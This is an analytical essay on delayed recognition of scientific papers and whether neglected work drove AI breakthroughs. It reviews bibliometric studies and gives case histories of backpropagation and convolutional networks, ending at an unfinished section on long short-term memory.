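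Some of the top papers had hardly been overlooked in the ordinary sense. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which has an awakening date of 2002, is a founding work of principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many variables with a few. Statisticians used the technique for much of the twentieth century, but they often learned it from later accounts and cited those instead. A citation history measures attention to a paper, which can differ greatly from how much people use its idea.

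The awakening dates are also suspicious. Eleven of the fifteen highest-scoring papers woke between 1997 and 2007, although they were published between 1901 and 1958. Growth in publishing probably accounts for some of this clustering. The number of papers a year in van Raan's database rose from about 657,000 in 1980 to more than a million in 2000. Van Raan corrected for that growth, but B is calculated from raw counts, so a paper cited by a constant share of the literature will appear to gain attention as the literature expands. Ke and colleagues themselves warn against comparing scores across disciplines or periods.

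### Rare, common or a myth

By 2004 Garfield had come to doubt that delayed recognition mattered much. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) followed 450,000 papers from the 1980 index and found only 60 that started slowly and later became highly cited. They concluded that nearly all significant research attracts plenty of citations within three to five years. Ke and colleagues, by contrast, call sleeping beauties "far from exceptional". Aghayeva reckons their study raised the estimated share of sleeping beauties at least a hundredfold, from van Raan's 0.01% of papers. But Ke and colleagues deliberately set no cut-off, so any such multiple depends on the cut-off the reader chooses.

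The counts that use a cut-off are easier to compare. One of them, a later search of physics in van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), covered only papers that had already slept for ten years.

| Study | Papers searched | What counted as delayed recognition | Cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield, 1990 | 750 most-cited papers, 1945–1988 | At most 10 citations a year at age 10, ten times as many at age 20 | about 270 |
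| Glänzel and Garfield, 2004 | 450,000 papers from 1980 | Few citations for 5 years, then at least 50, or ten times a journal-based average, in the next 15 | 1.3 |
| van Raan, 2004 | About 1 million papers from 1988 | At most 1 citation a year for 10 years, then more than 20 in the next 4 | 0.5 |
| van Raan, 2015 | About 1.04 million physics papers with at most 1 citation a year for 10 years | At least 5 citations a year for the next 10 | 3.8 |

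The searches that began with ordinary or neglected papers found between 0.5 and 4 cases of delayed recognition per 10,000 papers, which is fairly close agreement given how much their rules differ. Allowing up to two citations a year during the period of neglect would raise the 2004 figure from 0.5 to 3.6. Garfield's earlier figure is far higher because he began with papers that were already famous and used a lenient rule, which admitted Ahlquist's paper even though it averaged eight citations a year during its supposed neglect.

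These rates measure different things. The share of all papers that are sleeping beauties is tiny partly because most papers never become important. The more relevant figure for judging whether jumps come from overlooked work is the share of important papers that had a slow start. If, for example, 1% of the papers from 1980 eventually became highly cited, Glänzel and Garfield's 60 cases would be 1.3% of those 4,500 papers instead of 0.013% of all papers. Garfield's count of about 20 in 750 is closer to the relevant figure, but about 97% of those papers still did not fit the pattern. On this evidence, delayed recognition is real but is not the usual way papers become important.

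In the physics search, only 389 of the 1.04 million neglected papers, or about one in 2,700, later gained recognition. This is the base rate for anyone trying to identify sleeping beauties before they are recognized. In Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, van Raan remarks that most unnoticed papers will stay that way because they are not interesting.

The definitions can disagree about a single paper. Mir and Ausloos tried them on Garfield's 1980 essay, which named the phenomenon. The essay failed Garfield's test, which they read as applying to total citations over the decade, because it had 21 by 1990 and never came close to a tenfold rise. Sixteen of the 21 were Garfield's own. Van Raan's approach excludes self-citations, which leaves ten citations in the essay's first 25 years, followed by 20 between 2007 and 2010. Mir and Ausloos call this a clear case of a sleeping beauty,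 although 20 is one fewer than the minimum for the lowest class of awakening that van Raan counted in 2004. The beauty coefficient is 160 or 145, depending on which of two years tied for the most citations is treated as the peak.

The choice of database also matters. When Mir and Ausloos looked up the essay in September 2025, Scopus listed 45 citations, the Web of Science 93 and Google Scholar 205. This gap is unusually large because Garfield published the essay in his own magazine, which the databases cover badly. But B depends so much on the years with few citations that a few missing records could change a paper's score considerably.

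### Sleeping papers and practical uses

Van Raan later studied whether sleeping beauties were also delayed inventions. Using the rule in the last row of the table, he found 389 sleeping beauties in physics, 265 in chemistry, and 367 in engineering and computer science. He judged more than half to be application-oriented, based largely on their journals and research themes. One example is a 1994 paper by two researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT, on flat honeycomb sheets of silicon atoms. It drew little notice for almost 15 years, until people working on graphene took an interest. Whether more than half is a remarkable share depends on how many ordinary papers would also count as application-oriented, especially as van Raan's definition of physics includes materials science.

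Patent citations are a more direct sign of use. Van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, found that patents cited 16% of the sleeping beauties in physics, 23% of those in chemistry, and 29% of those in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers in the database. This comparison somewhat favors the sleeping beauties, because they have all become fairly well known by definition, while the 4% includes papers that nobody read. A fairer test would compare them with papers from the same fields that had just as many citations but gained them sooner.

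The first patent citation came 12 to 14 years after publication on average, sometimes before other scientists had noticed the paper. In those cases, the people best placed to use the paper may not have overlooked it. Patent citations are only loose evidence of this, because patent examiners can add references that the inventors never relied on.

Van Raan also found that the average delay before a patent citation fell by about five years between papers from the early 1980s and those from the early 1990s. This might mean that inventors now find useful papers sooner, but the average would be shorter for the later papers anyway, because they had less time to be cited. The patent data came from a 2012 edition of the database, which gave a paper from 1980 about three decades to receive its first citation and one from 1994 less than two. Van Raan's own reason for caution is that delays varied widely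 within each period.

### Whether breakthroughs draw on old work

Researchers have also looked at what successful papers cite. The University of Michigan's *Scientific papers using old and new knowledge get most attention* describes an analysis of scientific papers and nearly 5.4 million American patents. Work was about twice as likely to become highly cited if its references had a low average age and a wide spread of ages. For example, a list of nine two-year-old references and one 32-year-old reference has an average age of five years and a standard deviation of nine. Ten five-year-old references have the same average age but no spread, so they fit the pattern much less well than the first list, which combines recent work with something much older.

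The result is similar for subject matter. Uzzi, Mukherjee and Stringer examined 17.9 million papers and found that the highest-impact papers mostly combined earlier work in very conventional ways but included a few unusual combinations. Such papers were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. Neither pattern requires the earlier work to have been neglected, since an old reference may be to a famous textbook from 1950.

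The popularity of earlier work is more relevant to this question than its age, and team size seems to affect whether researchers build on popular work. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that large teams developed recent, popular ideas and got attention at once, while small teams drew on older, less common ideas and waited longer for recognition.

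Wu and colleagues call a work disruptive when later authors cite it without also citing the sources it built on. They score a paper by counting the later papers that cite it but none of its references (*a*), those that cite both it and its references (*b*), and those that cite only its references (*r*). The score is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *r*), so counts of 60, 20 and 20 give 0.4. A paper built on obscure work has an advantage because few people cite its references in any case, which keeps *b* and *r* small. Some of the connection between forgotten ideas and disruption may therefore come from how the score is calculated.

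The role of team size is also in dispute. *Small teams disrupt* (2026) reports on a preprint by Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou, who argue that how collaborators work together drives disruption, and that team size was mostly a proxy for it. If they are right, a small team is not in itself a sign that somebody is about to revive a neglected idea.

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study to measure delay directly. The researchers mapped the concepts in 34 million papers published between 1900 and 2020, linking two concepts when a paper first brought them together. Occasionally a new link closes a chain of concepts into a ring with no links across it, which the researchers treat as a gap for others to fill. For example, Leonard Adleman's 1994 use of DNA to solve a mathematical routing problem closed a ring of five concepts.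 About two years later, another paper filled the gap by linking two of those concepts, DNA computing and Boolean circuits.

Fewer than 1% of papers open a gap in this way. Over their first five years, these papers received 6.1% fewer citations than papers with no new combinations, but over twenty years they received 31.4% more. The crossover came at about eight years. Papers that made a new combination without opening a gap showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with 1.9% fewer citations over five years and 6.0% more over twenty. Gap-opening papers also had higher sleeping-beauty scores after adjustment for total citations. Hindsight may have contributed slightly to these results, because the database applies a modern classification of concepts to old papers as well as new ones.

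A slower start is therefore typical of work that opens new territory, but a 6% shortfall is too small to count as neglect. Some of the clearest examples did not start slowly. Adleman's paper had 253 citations within five years, and the Penn Treebank, a 1993 collection of grammatically annotated text that helped make the study of language data-driven, had 280.

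## Citation histories in computer science and machine learning

Counts across all of science are a poor guide to machine learning, because fields publish and cite very differently. In *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017) searched for delayed recognition in computer science alone. They started with the more than two million computer science papers in Microsoft Academic Search and kept the 178,383 that had at least 20 citations by 2011.

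The researchers averaged each paper's yearly citations over five years to smooth out bumps, then divided each value by the paper's highest, so that its best year became 1. A paper counted as a sleeping beauty if these values stayed below 0.20 for its first ten years. For example, a paper that peaked at 50 citations a year had to stay below ten a year throughout its first decade. This rule picked out 5,086 papers, or 2.85%. They got roughly the same set when they varied the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25, or the period from eight to twelve years.

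The rates for individual subfields look much lower because they are shares of all papers, including those with hardly any citations. In algorithms and theory, 0.69% of papers became sleeping beauties, compared with 0.23% in machine learning and pattern recognition and 0.21% in artificial intelligence. On the same basis, the rate for computer science as a whole is about 0.25%. There is no sign that AI researchers were unusually prone to overlooking papers up to 2011.

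As before, the more relevant figure is the share of important papers that had a slow start. A quarter of the sleeping beauties had at least 100 citations, compared with less than 11% of the full set. About 1,270 of the at most 19,600 papers with 100 citations or more were therefore sleeping beauties, which is at least 6.5%. The share must be higher among older papers, because the total includes papers published after about 2001, which had no time to be little cited for ten years and then gain recognition. Delayed recognition is thus much more common among influential computer science papers than among papers in general, but it still occurs in only a minority of them.

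Van Raan instead measured how often neglected papers recover. He found 367 sleeping beauties in engineering and computer science among 1,155,532 papers that had already slept for ten years, or about one in 3,150. That rate is slightly lower than in physics. He gives no separate figure for computer science.

Other definitions give very different counts. Dey and colleagues applied two earlier methods to their 178,383 papers. One classed 169,209 of them (about 95%) as sleeping beauties. The other identified 38,570, only 465 of which were among the 5,086.

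### What woke the papers

Dey and colleagues identified each sleeping beauty's prince by looking for a paper that cited the sleeping beauty within three years of its awakening and that later authors often cited alongside it. The sleeping beauty was typically a general method, and the prince extended or applied it. For example, a tutorial on speech recognition, which the database dates to 1990, awakened a 1973 paper on the Viterbi algorithm, a method for finding the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a series of noisy observations. The most extreme case was Garfield's 1955 proposal for an index of scientific citations, which slept for more than 40 years until Jon Kleinberg cited it in a 1999 paper on finding authoritative web pages.

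Most of the sleeping beauties drew their later citations from five to seven subfields of computer science. Seventy-seven papers interested only one subfield, usually language and speech, where other researchers had improved on the original method. Another 77, mostly describing general tools such as methods for solving problems on networks, drew citations from 20 or more subfields. As with Zachary's data, the later users may not have existed when the papers were published. Kleinberg's use for Garfield's idea, for example, depended on the web.

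Two of the published examples are not sleeping beauties in the ordinary sense. One is James Cooley and John Tukey's 1965 paper on the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of breaking a signal into its frequencies. Engineers took it up within a few years, but few computer science papers existed then to cite it. The other is a highly cited paper on managing internet traffic. It came out in 1998, but the database dates it to 1978, which accounts for its apparent twenty years of neglect. With 5,086 cases, nobody can check every date by hand, and a wrong date can easily produce a late peak in citations.

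### A ranking that cannot measure prevalence

Hu, Chen and Cui (2023), in *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*, searched for sleeping beauties in AI alone. They took the 5,245 most-cited of 524,599 papers from 1990 to 2010 and compared each paper's citation history with that of Albert Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, which attracted little attention for about 65 years. They reported the closest 1% (52 papers) and the closest 5% (262 papers) as sleeping beauties. The chosen percentages determine these counts, so the study can't show how common sleeping beauties are.

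Those numbers are simply 1% and 5% of 5,245. If researchers had recognised every paper in the sample immediately, the method would still have produced 52 sleeping beauties, because it always selects the closest 1%.

Another problem is the measure of similarity, dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two histories to find their best match. One year in the first can match several in the second, so a history of 0, 1 matches a history of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 perfectly. This is useful for comparing papers of different ages, but it ignores how long the citations took to arrive, which is the main thing that makes a paper a sleeping beauty. The average distance from Einstein's paper also fell from 1.18 for papers published in 1990 to 0.64 for those published in 2010, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the citation record may affect the results. The ranking could still be a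 reasonable way to choose papers for a person to read.

### How a growing field distorts the measure

The beauty coefficient compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line up to its best year, so growth in a field can look like the end of neglect. Suppose a paper gets ten citations a year for its first ten years, from age 0 to age 9, and then 400 at age 10. The line rises by 39 citations a year, which puts the paper 39*t* citations below it at age *t*. Dividing by that year's ten citations gives 3.9*t*, and the sum over ages 0 to 9 is

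B = 3.9 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 3.9 × 45 = 175.5.

That is far above the threshold of about 33 for the top 1% across science, yet the paper was not overlooked, since it got 100 citations in its first ten years. If its field had also grown 40-fold when the paper was ten years old, the paper's share of the field's attention would not have changed.

Real fields grow more gradually. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) counts 696 machine learning submissions to the preprint server arXiv in 2013 and 13,754 in 2022. A paper cited by a constant share of those submissions would have a beauty coefficient of only about 9, so a decade of very fast growth is not enough by itself to produce an extreme score. The distortion is far worse when a field stays small for a long time and then booms. A paper that received ten citations a year until age 20, then climbed steadily to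 400 a year at age 30, would score more than 270.

Dey and colleagues' rule has a similar weakness. A paper with a constant share of attention will qualify if its field grows more than fivefold after the paper's first decade. To guard against this, they checked that none of their sleeping beauties had more than 50 citations in its first ten years. But 50 citations could be a lot in the 1960s, as the case of the fast Fourier transform suggests.

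Dividing each year's citations by the size of that year's literature corrects for the growth of the field. *The Memory of Science* (2016) makes this kind of adjustment for individual researchers. It estimates that citation inflation raised one measure of their impact by about 23% a decade in biology and 39% in physics. The correction matters much more in machine learning, where the literature on arXiv grew almost twentyfold in nine years.

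Dividing by the size of the field can also overcorrect, because the revival of an old method may have caused the field's growth. If thousands of people enter a field because neural networks have started to work, correcting for their arrival removes part of the awakening being measured.

### What the records leave out

Most of the citation data end too early to show how deep learning affected citations to older papers. Dey and colleagues' data stop in 2011, the year before AlexNet. Van Raan's run to 2013, but his rule needs twenty years of citations, so the newest paper that could qualify came out in 1994. Both studies would therefore count a paper rediscovered because of the deep-learning boom as an ordinary obscure paper. One possible case is the long short-term memory network, a 1997 design for processing sequences. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) mentions it as an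 idea that became prominent only after computing had advanced.

*Deep Learning in Science* (2020) describes a first boom in neural network publications, a decline and then a much bigger boom, so this research did not follow a simple pattern of sleep and awakening either. A paper from the first boom might have had plenty of early readers and then been out of fashion for fifteen years. Rules that require a quiet first decade exclude such a paper, even if people later neglected it when they could have used it.

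Citation databases cover conferences poorly, a serious gap for a field that publishes mainly at conferences. Of the ten leading AI conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) chose to study in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, three were missing from Scopus, one of the largest databases. One of the three was NeurIPS, which published the AlexNet paper. When a database omits a conference paper, it also omits the citations in that paper, so a method that was popular at conferences can look as if nobody read about it.

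Citations can also go to later accounts of a method, as they did with Pearson's 1901 paper. The 1973 Viterbi paper is an exposition of an algorithm that Andrew Viterbi had published in 1967, so its awakening is poor evidence of when people started using the algorithm. If somebody reinvents an idea, the citations go to the reinvention and the original may never awaken, so a count of sleeping beauties would leave out some of the most thoroughly overlooked papers.

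Papers and ideas match only loosely, because several papers may develop one idea and one paper may contain several. A citation of the AlexNet paper may refer to its network design, its use of graphics chips, or just its result. To find out whether an idea was neglected, one would have to combine the citation histories of all the papers that contain it and read enough of the citing sentences to see which idea they are about.

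### How quickly the field forgets

If AI researchers rarely cite old papers, useful ones are more likely to go unread. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined about 71,500 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. About 62% of the references were to work from the previous five years. The share that was at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014 and then fell to about 17.5% in 2021.

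Much of that fall in the share of old references comes from longer reference lists. The average paper in 2021 had 42% more references than in 2014. If a 2014 paper had 100 references, 30 of them old, its 2021 equivalent would have 142, about 25 of them old. By this rough calculation, the share of old references fell by more than 40%, but the number per paper fell by only about a sixth.

Nguyen and Eger compared about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 fields and calculated the mean age of their references. The mean age, averaged over four AI fields, fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022.

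| Field | Mean reference age, 2013 (years) | Mean reference age, 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics (phenomenology) | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The general AI category exaggerates the fall. Its mean reference age dropped by more than five years between 2013 and 2014 while its submissions halved, which suggests that the 2013 papers were an unusual batch. Without that category, the average for AI fell from about 10.5 years to 6.6. This is still a large change, whereas references in algorithms and particle physics got older. The decline in AI had almost stopped by 2020.

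Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 had a mean reference age of 4.79 years if industry funded them and 5.03 years if they had no declared funding. The gap of about three months is too small to be much evidence that companies overlook older work.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares the age of references in two similar areas of research. Reward models score an AI system's answers during training, much as evaluation metrics score the quality of generated text. In papers from 2025, the average reference was 3.6 years old in work on reward models and 5.0 years old in work on evaluation metrics. The paper treats this as a sign both that researchers are missing insights from before language models became popular and that the subject is moving fast.

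### Neglect or growth

Nguyen and Eger argue that a growing field naturally cites recent papers. When a field publishes far more papers each year, most of the papers available to cite are recent, and new methods quickly replace old ones.

A simple model shows how much growth in the literature could explain about the age of references. Suppose researchers chose their references at random from everything in print, and the literature had always grown at a continuous rate *g*. The number of papers of age *a* would then be proportional to e^(−*ga*), and the average reference would be 1/*g* years old. At 10% growth a year the average age is ten years, and at 20% it is five. The average age falls only if growth speeds up.

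Submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, a continuous rate of about 18% a year. At that rate, the model gives an average reference age of 5.5 years, compared with the actual figure of 6.15 for NLP in 2022. Growth in the field could therefore explain the young references without researchers having become less willing to read old papers. Researchers may still overlook useful work, because someone with the same reading time and five times as many papers to choose from will miss more of them.

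Wahle and colleagues sampled a database of about 240 million papers and found that references to older work had declined from an earlier peak in many fields, by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning. They reject growth in the number of papers as the main explanation. When they adjusted for it by dividing the mean reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers published, the decline in NLP shrank only to 10.4%.

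This adjustment seems to work in the wrong direction. If growth in the number of papers makes references younger, a correction should raise the figure for years with many papers, but dividing by a number that increases with volume lowers it. The adjustment should therefore have made the decline larger. If both declines cover the same years, the adjusted decline could be smaller only if the database recorded fewer NLP papers at the end than at the peak. Incomplete records for recent years are a more likely explanation for that than a shrinking field.

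Their other evidence is better. In computer science as a whole, the number of papers and the age of references rose together between 2000 and 2010 (correlation 0.62), but moved in opposite directions over the next decade (correlation −0.54). More papers therefore do not always mean younger references, although a change in the rate of growth could still explain the reversal. References have also become younger in fields without a boom like AI's, such as psychology and sociology, which suggests a wider cause. Wahle and colleagues propose preprint servers and pressure to publish, among other possibilities.

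The dispute cannot settle whether AI researchers overlook useful ideas. Singh and colleagues say that citation data cannot measure this directly, because an expert has to judge which old papers were good and relevant, and how many of them a paper should cite. The amount of old work a field cites doesn't show whether it has missed an important paper.

### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to link delayed recognition to gains in what AI systems can do, though several from 2025 and 2026 come close. Kedrick and colleagues measured delayed recognition across science but did not measure technical performance. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) notes that AI's dominant approach was a minority programme for decades, and studies how breakthroughs narrow researchers' attention. This narrowing could explain why work is neglected, but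 the paper does not show that neglected work later caused a jump.

*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) provides some evidence against the idea that capability jumps come from overlooked work. Experts named ten breakthrough papers, and the most-cited reference in each was already highly popular. Recent advances in AI follow the same pattern, according to the study. However, popular papers are more likely to appear in any reference list, and a breakthrough can combine one famous paper with several obscure ones.

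The closest study within machine learning is Huang's *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations between 2017 and 2025. Huang scored 22,302 of them by how much the later work that built on each paper differed from the earlier work it drew on. Reviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to this score, and rejected papers scored as high on average as accepted ones. The comparison leaves out many failures, because 71% of rejected papers never reappeared anywhere.

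Huang compares 1,119 of the papers to sleeping beauties because they had high scores but weak or divided reviews. The conference had rejected 83.7% of them. But Huang defines a high score as one in the top tenth, about 2,230 papers, regardless of its actual value. Since the ratings were unrelated to the scores, many of these papers were bound to have poor reviews by chance. The count of 1,119 therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers miss something important, for much the same reason that Hu and colleagues' 52 papers don't measure how common sleeping beauties are in AI. The score also measures influence on later papers, and a paper can redirect a lot of research without making any system more capable.

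A study that could answer the question would start with gains in capability and trace them back to earlier work, because starting with famous old papers would turn up only the ones that succeeded. Researchers would need a dated list, drawn from the capability records, of both jumps and ordinary improvements to check whether overlooked work is more common behind the jumps.

Next, the researchers would identify the techniques in each system and trace each one to its earliest usable publication. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) has shown that part of this is feasible on a large scale. It used GPT-5 to read 3,819 AI papers and select the five to ten earlier works that each depended on most, based on how often and in what terms the paper cited them. This method finds only cited predecessors, so the researchers would also have to search for uncited earlier versions and ask specialists whether those versions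 contain the same idea.

The researchers would then measure the delay for each idea instead of each paper. They would add up citations to the original paper, its reinventions and textbook accounts, and divide by the size of the field. The data would have to include conference papers and preprints. To tell overlooked ideas from impractical ones, they would estimate when the necessary chips and datasets became available, and count neglect only from then. For AlexNet's design, that would give a delay of about three years.

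Each technique would also need a weight for its contribution. Suppose four techniques reduced the compute a system needs by factors of 10, 2, 2 and 1.25, for a combined factor of 50, and only one of the twofold savings came from overlooked work. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the overlooked technique's share of the gain is log 2 / log 50, or about 18%. Counting techniques equally would give 25%. Both figures assume that each technique helps by the same factor whether or not the others are present.

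Finally, the researchers would need two comparison groups. One would contain techniques from the same years that had equally few early citations but never proved useful, and the other would contain techniques behind ordinary progress. Without these groups, even a long list of neglected ideas behind famous systems would be hard to interpret, because at least 6.5% of highly cited computer science papers received few citations at first.

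There may be too few jumps for a clear answer. If the four candidate jumps yielded 40 separate techniques, and slow starts were no more common among them than that 6.5%, two or three would have slow starts on average. Six or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the study could detect a strong effect but probably not a modest one. Including hundreds of smaller gains would make the study more sensitive but would require much more tracing.

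## Case histories up to the transformer

Nobody has systematically traced the origins of the techniques behind AI's gains, but a few of these techniques have well-documented histories. The four that matter most to the systems described so far are backpropagation, convolutional networks, long short-term memory networks, and the attention mechanism on which the transformer is built. Convolutional networks best fit the story of an overlooked idea that caused a jump, and the transformer fits it least.

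### Backpropagation

Training a network requires knowing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Measuring this by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take 60 million extra runs per adjustment for AlexNet. Backpropagation calculates it for every weight in a single backward pass. This works because a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the later layers, so the calculations for the later layers can be reused for the earlier ones.

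Take a network with one unit in each of two layers. The first multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w*₁ to give *h*, and the second multiplies *h* by *w*₂ to give the output *y*. The error is *E* = (*y* − *t*)²/2, where *t* is the correct answer. With *x* = 2, *w*₁ = 3, *w*₂ = 0.5 and *t* = 1, the forward pass gives *h* = 6, *y* = 3 and *E* = 2. The backward pass starts from the output:

- ∂*E*/∂*y* = *y* − *t* = 2
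- ∂*E*/∂*w*₂ = 2 × *h* = 12
- ∂*E*/∂*h* = 2 × *w*₂ = 1
- ∂*E*/∂*w*₁ = 1 × *x* = 2

The 2 on the first line feeds into everything below it. In a bigger network, each layer reuses the results of the layer after it in the same way. Mathematicians call the general method the reverse mode of differentiation. Griewank (2012) shows in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that it takes a small fixed multiple of the computation needed for one ordinary run, however many weights there are.

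Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, worked out the method behind backpropagation in 1970 to estimate how rounding errors build up in long computations. He wrote his master's thesis in Finnish, published some of the results in English only in 1976, and did not present them as an efficient way to calculate derivatives. The work drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, found almost no citations of the thesis before the 2010s.

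Other fields were already using the method. Griewank describes a chemical engineer who had it about five years before Linnainmaa, researchers who applied it to electronic circuits in the 1960s, and weather forecasters who used it to fit their models to past observations. Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987, when a colleague set him a challenge. Control theorists had known a continuous version since the 1950s.

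Neural network researchers badly wanted a method like backpropagation. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the early 1960s trying to train two-layer networks without one, and Widrow later said they would have given their eye teeth for it. Their units were either on or off, because biologists described real neurons as all-or-nothing. Backpropagation cannot train such units, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output exactly as it was, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the weight. Units whose output rises smoothly solve this problem, but they contradicted the accepted view of neurons, and to that extent backpropagation was premature in Stent's sense.

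Paul Werbos saw the remedy at Harvard in about 1971, and the response he received is the best evidence of neglect. His thesis committee was sceptical and told him to find a patron. He went to Marvin Minsky, co-author of a famous critique of early neural networks, who replied that everybody knew a neuron was a 1-0 spike generator and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. When Werbos wrote up a simplified version, the committee agreed it would work but thought it too trivial for a doctorate. He got his degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism to political data.

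Publication did little to spread the method. It went into a statistics program at MIT, so it first appeared in print in a computer manual. In 1975 Werbos lent his thesis to Laveen Kanal, who worked on pattern recognition, and it got buried under other papers on Kanal's desk. Its title referred to prediction in the behavioural sciences, and Kanal later wondered whether a mention of multilayer neural networks would have made a difference. Werbos mentioned the method in a 1978 article, but the appendix explaining it was cut because of a page limit. Much of this comes from an interview Werbos gave in 1993, though Kanal's account supports the part about the desk.

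David Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation in 1982 by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule for training a single layer. He said he hadn't known of Werbos's work. When he described the method to Geoffrey Hinton, Hinton told him it would fail because it would get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve even though much better settings exist. Hinton spent more than a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine. When he came back to backpropagation, none of the ten students he asked would program it, so he did it himself in a weekend. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in *Nature* in 1986, and it quickly became popular.

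Computers in 1970 were fast enough to demonstrate the method, though perhaps too slow for useful applications. Minsky said in 1991 that they may have been too slow, given that the method typically needs 100,000 repetitions, and Schmidhuber points out that computers in 1986 were about 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. But Hinton's first test used a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, which has 48 weights, leaving out the constant terms. At roughly six operations per weight per example, 100,000 examples take about 29 million operations. A large 1960s mainframe, at about 100,000 operations a second, would finish in about five minutes.

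Backpropagation therefore meets the criteria of age and neglect. The old papers did not lead to its revival, because Rumelhart worked it out independently, although a careful reader of Werbos's thesis could have started about a decade sooner. But backpropagation does not explain a jump in capability. AlexNet needed it to learn, but so did the digit reader of 1989, and the method had been famous for 26 years by the time AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

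### Who turned away from neural networks

The scepticism Werbos met was widespread. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, measured it using two collections of papers from the Web of Science. One contained 106,278 papers on "connectionist" methods, meaning neural networks and related methods. The other contained 65,522 on "symbolic" methods, which give a computer explicit rules and logical statements. For each period, they compared how many publications from each collection other papers cited, adjusting for the size of the whole database.

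Neural networks led at first, in the years of cybernetics, the early study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Symbolic methods overtook them in the early 1960s and led until the mid-1990s. The symbolic researchers had founded AI as a field, and included John McCarthy, who coined its name, Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Cardon and colleagues say that they mocked and ostracised neural network researchers. The split also appears in a map of the 100 authors cited most in AI papers, with the founders in one cluster and Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton at the centre of the other.

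By this measure, neural networks moved back ahead of symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, which counts against the belief that researchers ignored them until 2012. But by then symbolic AI was no longer their main competition. In computer vision, as Liu describes, researchers had settled on simpler learning methods, such as support vector machines, applied to hand-designed image features. The search terms for the symbolic collection would miss that work, while the connectionist terms include "artificial neural network", which takes in a great many engineering papers about small networks. The citation record shows that the AI establishment marginalised neural networks for about thirty years. It can't show how vision researchers regarded them in the decade before AlexNet, for which we have to rely on testimony.

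### Convolutional networks

Some of that testimony is in *La revanche des neurones*, the French version of the same article. An anonymous computer vision researcher recalls the meeting in Florence in October 2012 at which Alex Krizhevsky presented AlexNet. According to the researcher, the leading figures in the room objected that it could not work for object recognition, and they were shaken because it made ten years of careful tuning pointless. Fei-Fei Li asked LeCun whether the model was fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he replied that it was exactly the same. The details are not reliable, because the researcher told the story more than five years later, plainly enjoyed telling it, and got Krizhevsky's age wrong, putting it at about 17. LeCun's answer was right about the basic design, but not about the size of the network or its newer techniques.

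That design needs far fewer weights. For example, a filter of 5 × 5 weights fits in 24 × 24 positions on a 28 × 28 pixel image, so 25 weights produce 576 outputs. Connecting every pixel to each of 576 units would take about 450,000 weights. Some of AlexNet's layers lack this saving, but slides by Thorpe (2019) still list 630 million connections for its 60 million weights, so each weight is used in about ten connections on average.

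Kunihiko Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) described a network that recognised a pattern wherever it appeared, even if its shape or size changed slightly. Fukushima based the network's layout on what neurophysiologists had discovered about vision in mammals. The network organised itself in response to the patterns it received and did not use backpropagation, which hardly anyone working on neural networks knew about at the time. This largely explains why the decade that followed was quiet. Backpropagation became popular in 1986, and by 1989 LeCun's group at Bell Labs had used it to train a convolutional network.

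The developers of convolutional networks never abandoned the idea. By 1998, according to Wikipedia, LeCun and three colleagues could point to systems that read millions of cheques a day. Banks were thus relying on convolutional networks during the years when vision researchers were rejecting papers about them. Fukushima kept improving his own version for forty years, and *Recent advances in the deep CNN neocognitron* (Fukushima, 2019) describes the later changes. What changed for the field was the availability of fast graphics chips and a very large set of labelled photographs.

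Judged by the four tests, this is the strongest case. The design was more than thirty years old in 2012, most vision researchers had neglected it, and AlexNet's builders knew the earlier work. The evidence is weakest on contribution, because the AlexNet team did not measure how much of the gain came from convolution. Neglected work helped cause the 2012 jump, after a true delay of only about three years.

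### Long short-term memory

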